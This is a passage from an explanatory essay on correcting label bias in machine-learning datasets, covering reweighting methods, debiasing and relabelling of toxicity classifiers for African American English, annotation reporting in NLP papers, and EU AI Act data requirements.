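Pain scores were available for every knee, but developers often have only the labels they suspect are biased. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) propose correcting for this bias by changing how much each example counts during training, while leaving the labels themselves unchanged.

Their method assumes that annotators try to be accurate. The biased labels are then as close to the unbiased ones as they can be, given the overall amount of bias. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the simplest case, with one affected group, the assumption leads to a simple relationship for every item from that group:

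unbiased odds of the label = odds in the biased data × exp(λ)

The number λ is the same for the whole group. The developer must also specify what fair labels would look like, for example that both groups should receive the label equally often (demographic parity). The procedure trains a classifier, measures how far its predictions are from this condition, adjusts λ and the weights, and trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that, if the assumption holds, training on the reweighted data is equivalent to training on the unbiased labels with a somewhat different mix of items.

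Suppose that 20% of 1,000 posts in African American English (AAE) and 20% of 1,000 posts in standard English are hateful, but annotators flag 400 of the AAE posts and 200 of the standard English posts as hateful. The developer can give each "hateful" label on an AAE post a weight of 0.375. The 400 flags then count as 150, against 600 "harmless" labels, so "hateful" labels make up 20% of the weighted AAE total.

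This works if annotators were somewhat too strict about AAE posts in general. But suppose the 200 extra flags all fell on friendly posts containing a reclaimed slur, and annotators flagged every such post. Lower weights would not help, because the data would still contain no such post labeled "harmless". To reach 20% anyway, the procedure would have to keep lowering the weights until the classifier cleared other AAE posts. It would first clear those on which the annotators' labels were mixed, including some that really were hateful.

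The fairness condition can also be wrong. If the developer had collected AAE posts by searching for slurs, 40% of them might really be hateful, and reweighting would then spoil correct labels.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that the choice of fairness condition matters when labels wrongly mark some deserving members of one group as undeserving. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified for a job, but the labels mark 10 of the qualified women as unqualified. A perfect classifier accepts the 50 qualified men and the 50 qualified women. It accepts everyone labelled qualified in both groups, so it meets equal opportunity. But it also accepts 10 of the 60 women labelled unqualified and none of the men labelled unqualified, so it fails equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates.

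In this setting, the paper proves that reweighting and equal opportunity can recover the best classifier, while equalised odds and demographic parity are inadequate. If annotators instead add false accusations, as in the hate-speech example, equal opportunity becomes the wrong choice, because a perfect classifier judged against those labels would seem to miss many "hateful" posts from the group whose posts were wrongly flagged. Developers therefore need to know in which direction annotators err before choosing a correction.

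Jiang and Nachum tested their method on five standard datasets, and it often left the smallest gap between groups. However, they measured accuracy against the original labels, which might be biased. On one dataset, the task was to predict which communities had crime rates in the top 30%. Enforcing demographic parity raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%, about the same as answering "no" for every community.

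The researchers also ran a test on handwritten digits whose true labels they knew. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2". A classifier trained on these labels was 88.2% accurate. Reweighting raised its accuracy to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a classifier trained on the true labels. But the researchers had given the method the correct proportion of 2s, 10%, and had chosen which labels to change at random. A developer with stereotyped labels seldom knows the right answer so exactly or has errors spread so evenly.

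### Debiasing the model or relabelling the data

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared automatic corrections with new labels. They combined the "abusive" and "hateful" labels in the Founta dataset of tweets into one "toxic" label, then trained a classifier on the dataset in several ways.

One method, debiased training, pairs the main classifier with a weaker one whose only input is a tweet's estimated dialect. Because the weaker classifier already accounts for what dialect can predict, training pushes the main one to learn from other features. Developers then discard the weaker classifier. Other methods filter the data. One removes tweets that very simple classifiers label correctly, since these may contain misleading shortcuts. Another keeps only the third of the tweets whose labels were hardest for the classifier to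 learn.

To test relabelling, Zhou and colleagues took tweets in African American English (AAE) that were labelled toxic and had the language model GPT-3 rewrite them in white-aligned English. If the original classifier judged the rewritten version not toxic, they changed the AAE tweet's label to "not toxic". This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

The table shows how often each classifier flagged AAE tweets that annotators had labeled harmless. The last column shows how much more often the classifier flagged tweets by African American authors than tweets by white authors, using a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race.

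| Method | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Racial gap in flagging (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Removing easily predicted tweets | 16.8% | 4.3 |
| Keeping the hardest third | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Relabelling did best on both measures, although it changed only 12% of the toxic AAE labels. It also lowered the classifier's F1 score from 92.3 to 91.6. Zhou and colleagues point out that this score is not fully reliable because the test labels are also biased, so a model can score well by exploiting the bias.

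However, the comparison is slightly biased in favour of relabelling. The procedure could only remove "toxic" labels, and only from AAE tweets, so the classifier would probably have flagged fewer AAE tweets even if the researchers had picked the 954 tweets at random. A random control would have shown how much the choice of tweets mattered. GPT-3 also removed swearing from some tweets, which changes more than the dialect. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels, they agreed with 84% on average. The researchers present the procedure as a demonstration, warn against using it in practice, and recommend translations written by people and labels from AAE speakers.

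Debiased training was better at reducing false flags triggered by particular words. Without it, the classifier flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained general swear words. A version trained to rely less on a list of swear words, slurs and group names flagged 45%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. That drop may include both real mistakes and correct predictions counted as errors because the test labels were wrong.

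Researchers have continued to work on the model instead of the labels. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) applies counterfactual causal reasoning to toxicity classifiers, aiming to remove misleading influences and keep useful ones. Isley and colleagues also left the biased labels in place in their measures of merit for university applicants, but with that approach someone has to decide in advance what counts as merit.

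Current language models could rewrite tweets much better than GPT-3 did. But most of the models Törnberg tested rated African American English (AAE) as more toxic. Developers who use language models to relabel data should therefore have them judge the standard English version, and should check a sample with AAE speakers.

### Documenting annotators and guidelines

Outsiders can look for these problems only if they know how a dataset was made. Useful documentation would include the guidelines and their worked examples, how the designers recruited and trained annotators, the annotators' languages, dialects and relevant background, every individual answer, and the rule for merging them. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) criticized machine-learning research and teaching for routinely treating the making of "gold standard" labels as a black box and concentrating on what happens afterwards.

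*Who Annotates in NLP* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language processing researchers report about their annotation, using a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a sample that people had also coded, the model's answers matched the final answers about as closely as two people's answers matched each other.

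| Detail | Share of tasks that reported it |
|---|---|
| How researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Published guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Researchers often leave out the details that would help most in tracing a stereotype. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech reported annotators' demographics somewhat more often, but their reporting was no better overall. In the manually coded sample, annotators' political orientation was not reported for any of the 72 tasks, although attitudes can predict labels better than race does.

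The true rates may be lower still, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation. But a missing detail does not prove neglect, since researchers may have trained their annotators without reporting it.

In 2022, the main association for this field introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotators. Reporting was already improving before then. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial jump afterwards, and improvement slowed. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

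### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these practices for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Website moderation filters do not normally count as high-risk. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to manage the data they use for training, validation and testing, including how it is annotated, labelled and aggregated.

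Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A company that used medical costs as a measure of illness, for example, would have to state that assumption. Developers must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

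The article does not specify how to find errors or how much bias is acceptable. It also does not require matched tests or a record of who the annotators were. A developer who compares labels only with others from the same pool might find very few errors and conclude that the data comply.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally do not have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly.

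The same regulation moved the rules on sensitive data from Article 10 into a new Article 4a. Developers need such data to compare error rates between ethnic groups, but European privacy law restricts its use. Article 4a allows its use where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must keep the data secure, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

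### Whose values guide the correction?

Every correction depends on a judgment about what the labels should have been. Zhou and colleagues decided that a tweet should get the same label in both dialects, and Jiang and Nachum's method requires someone to specify what fair labels would look like. A developer who dislikes the annotators' labels could use the same tools to replace them with ones they prefer and call the result unbiased.

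Uncorrected labels also impose values, those of the annotators and of whoever wrote their instructions. This is the usual defense of correcting labels, but it does not show that the corrector's values are better. A stronger defense is that many corrections need few moral assumptions. Researchers who chose pain scores over radiologists' grades relied on a factual claim about what X-rays can show, which they could test. In a matched test, annotators only have to apply their own standard consistently. Someone who finds swearing offensive can keep flagging it, as long as they flag the same words with the same meaning in every dialect.

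The objection is strongest against corrections that force groups to have equal rates, because these depend on an assumption about how many people or posts in each group deserve the label. Reweighting can make that assumption harder to notice. Jiang and Nachum present it as legally safer than changing labels, which they say a court might regard as training on falsified data. But giving a label almost no weight has nearly the same effect on a model as deleting it.

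Developers cannot avoid the problem by declining to correct labels explicitly. Removing a category, as ImageNet's maintainers did, is also a judgment about what people may label, and soft labels preserve a stereotype in proportion to the number of annotators who hold it. Developers can make any correction easier to challenge by publishing the original labels, the new labels and the rule that produced each change. Critics could then train a model on each set of labels and compare the models' decisions.
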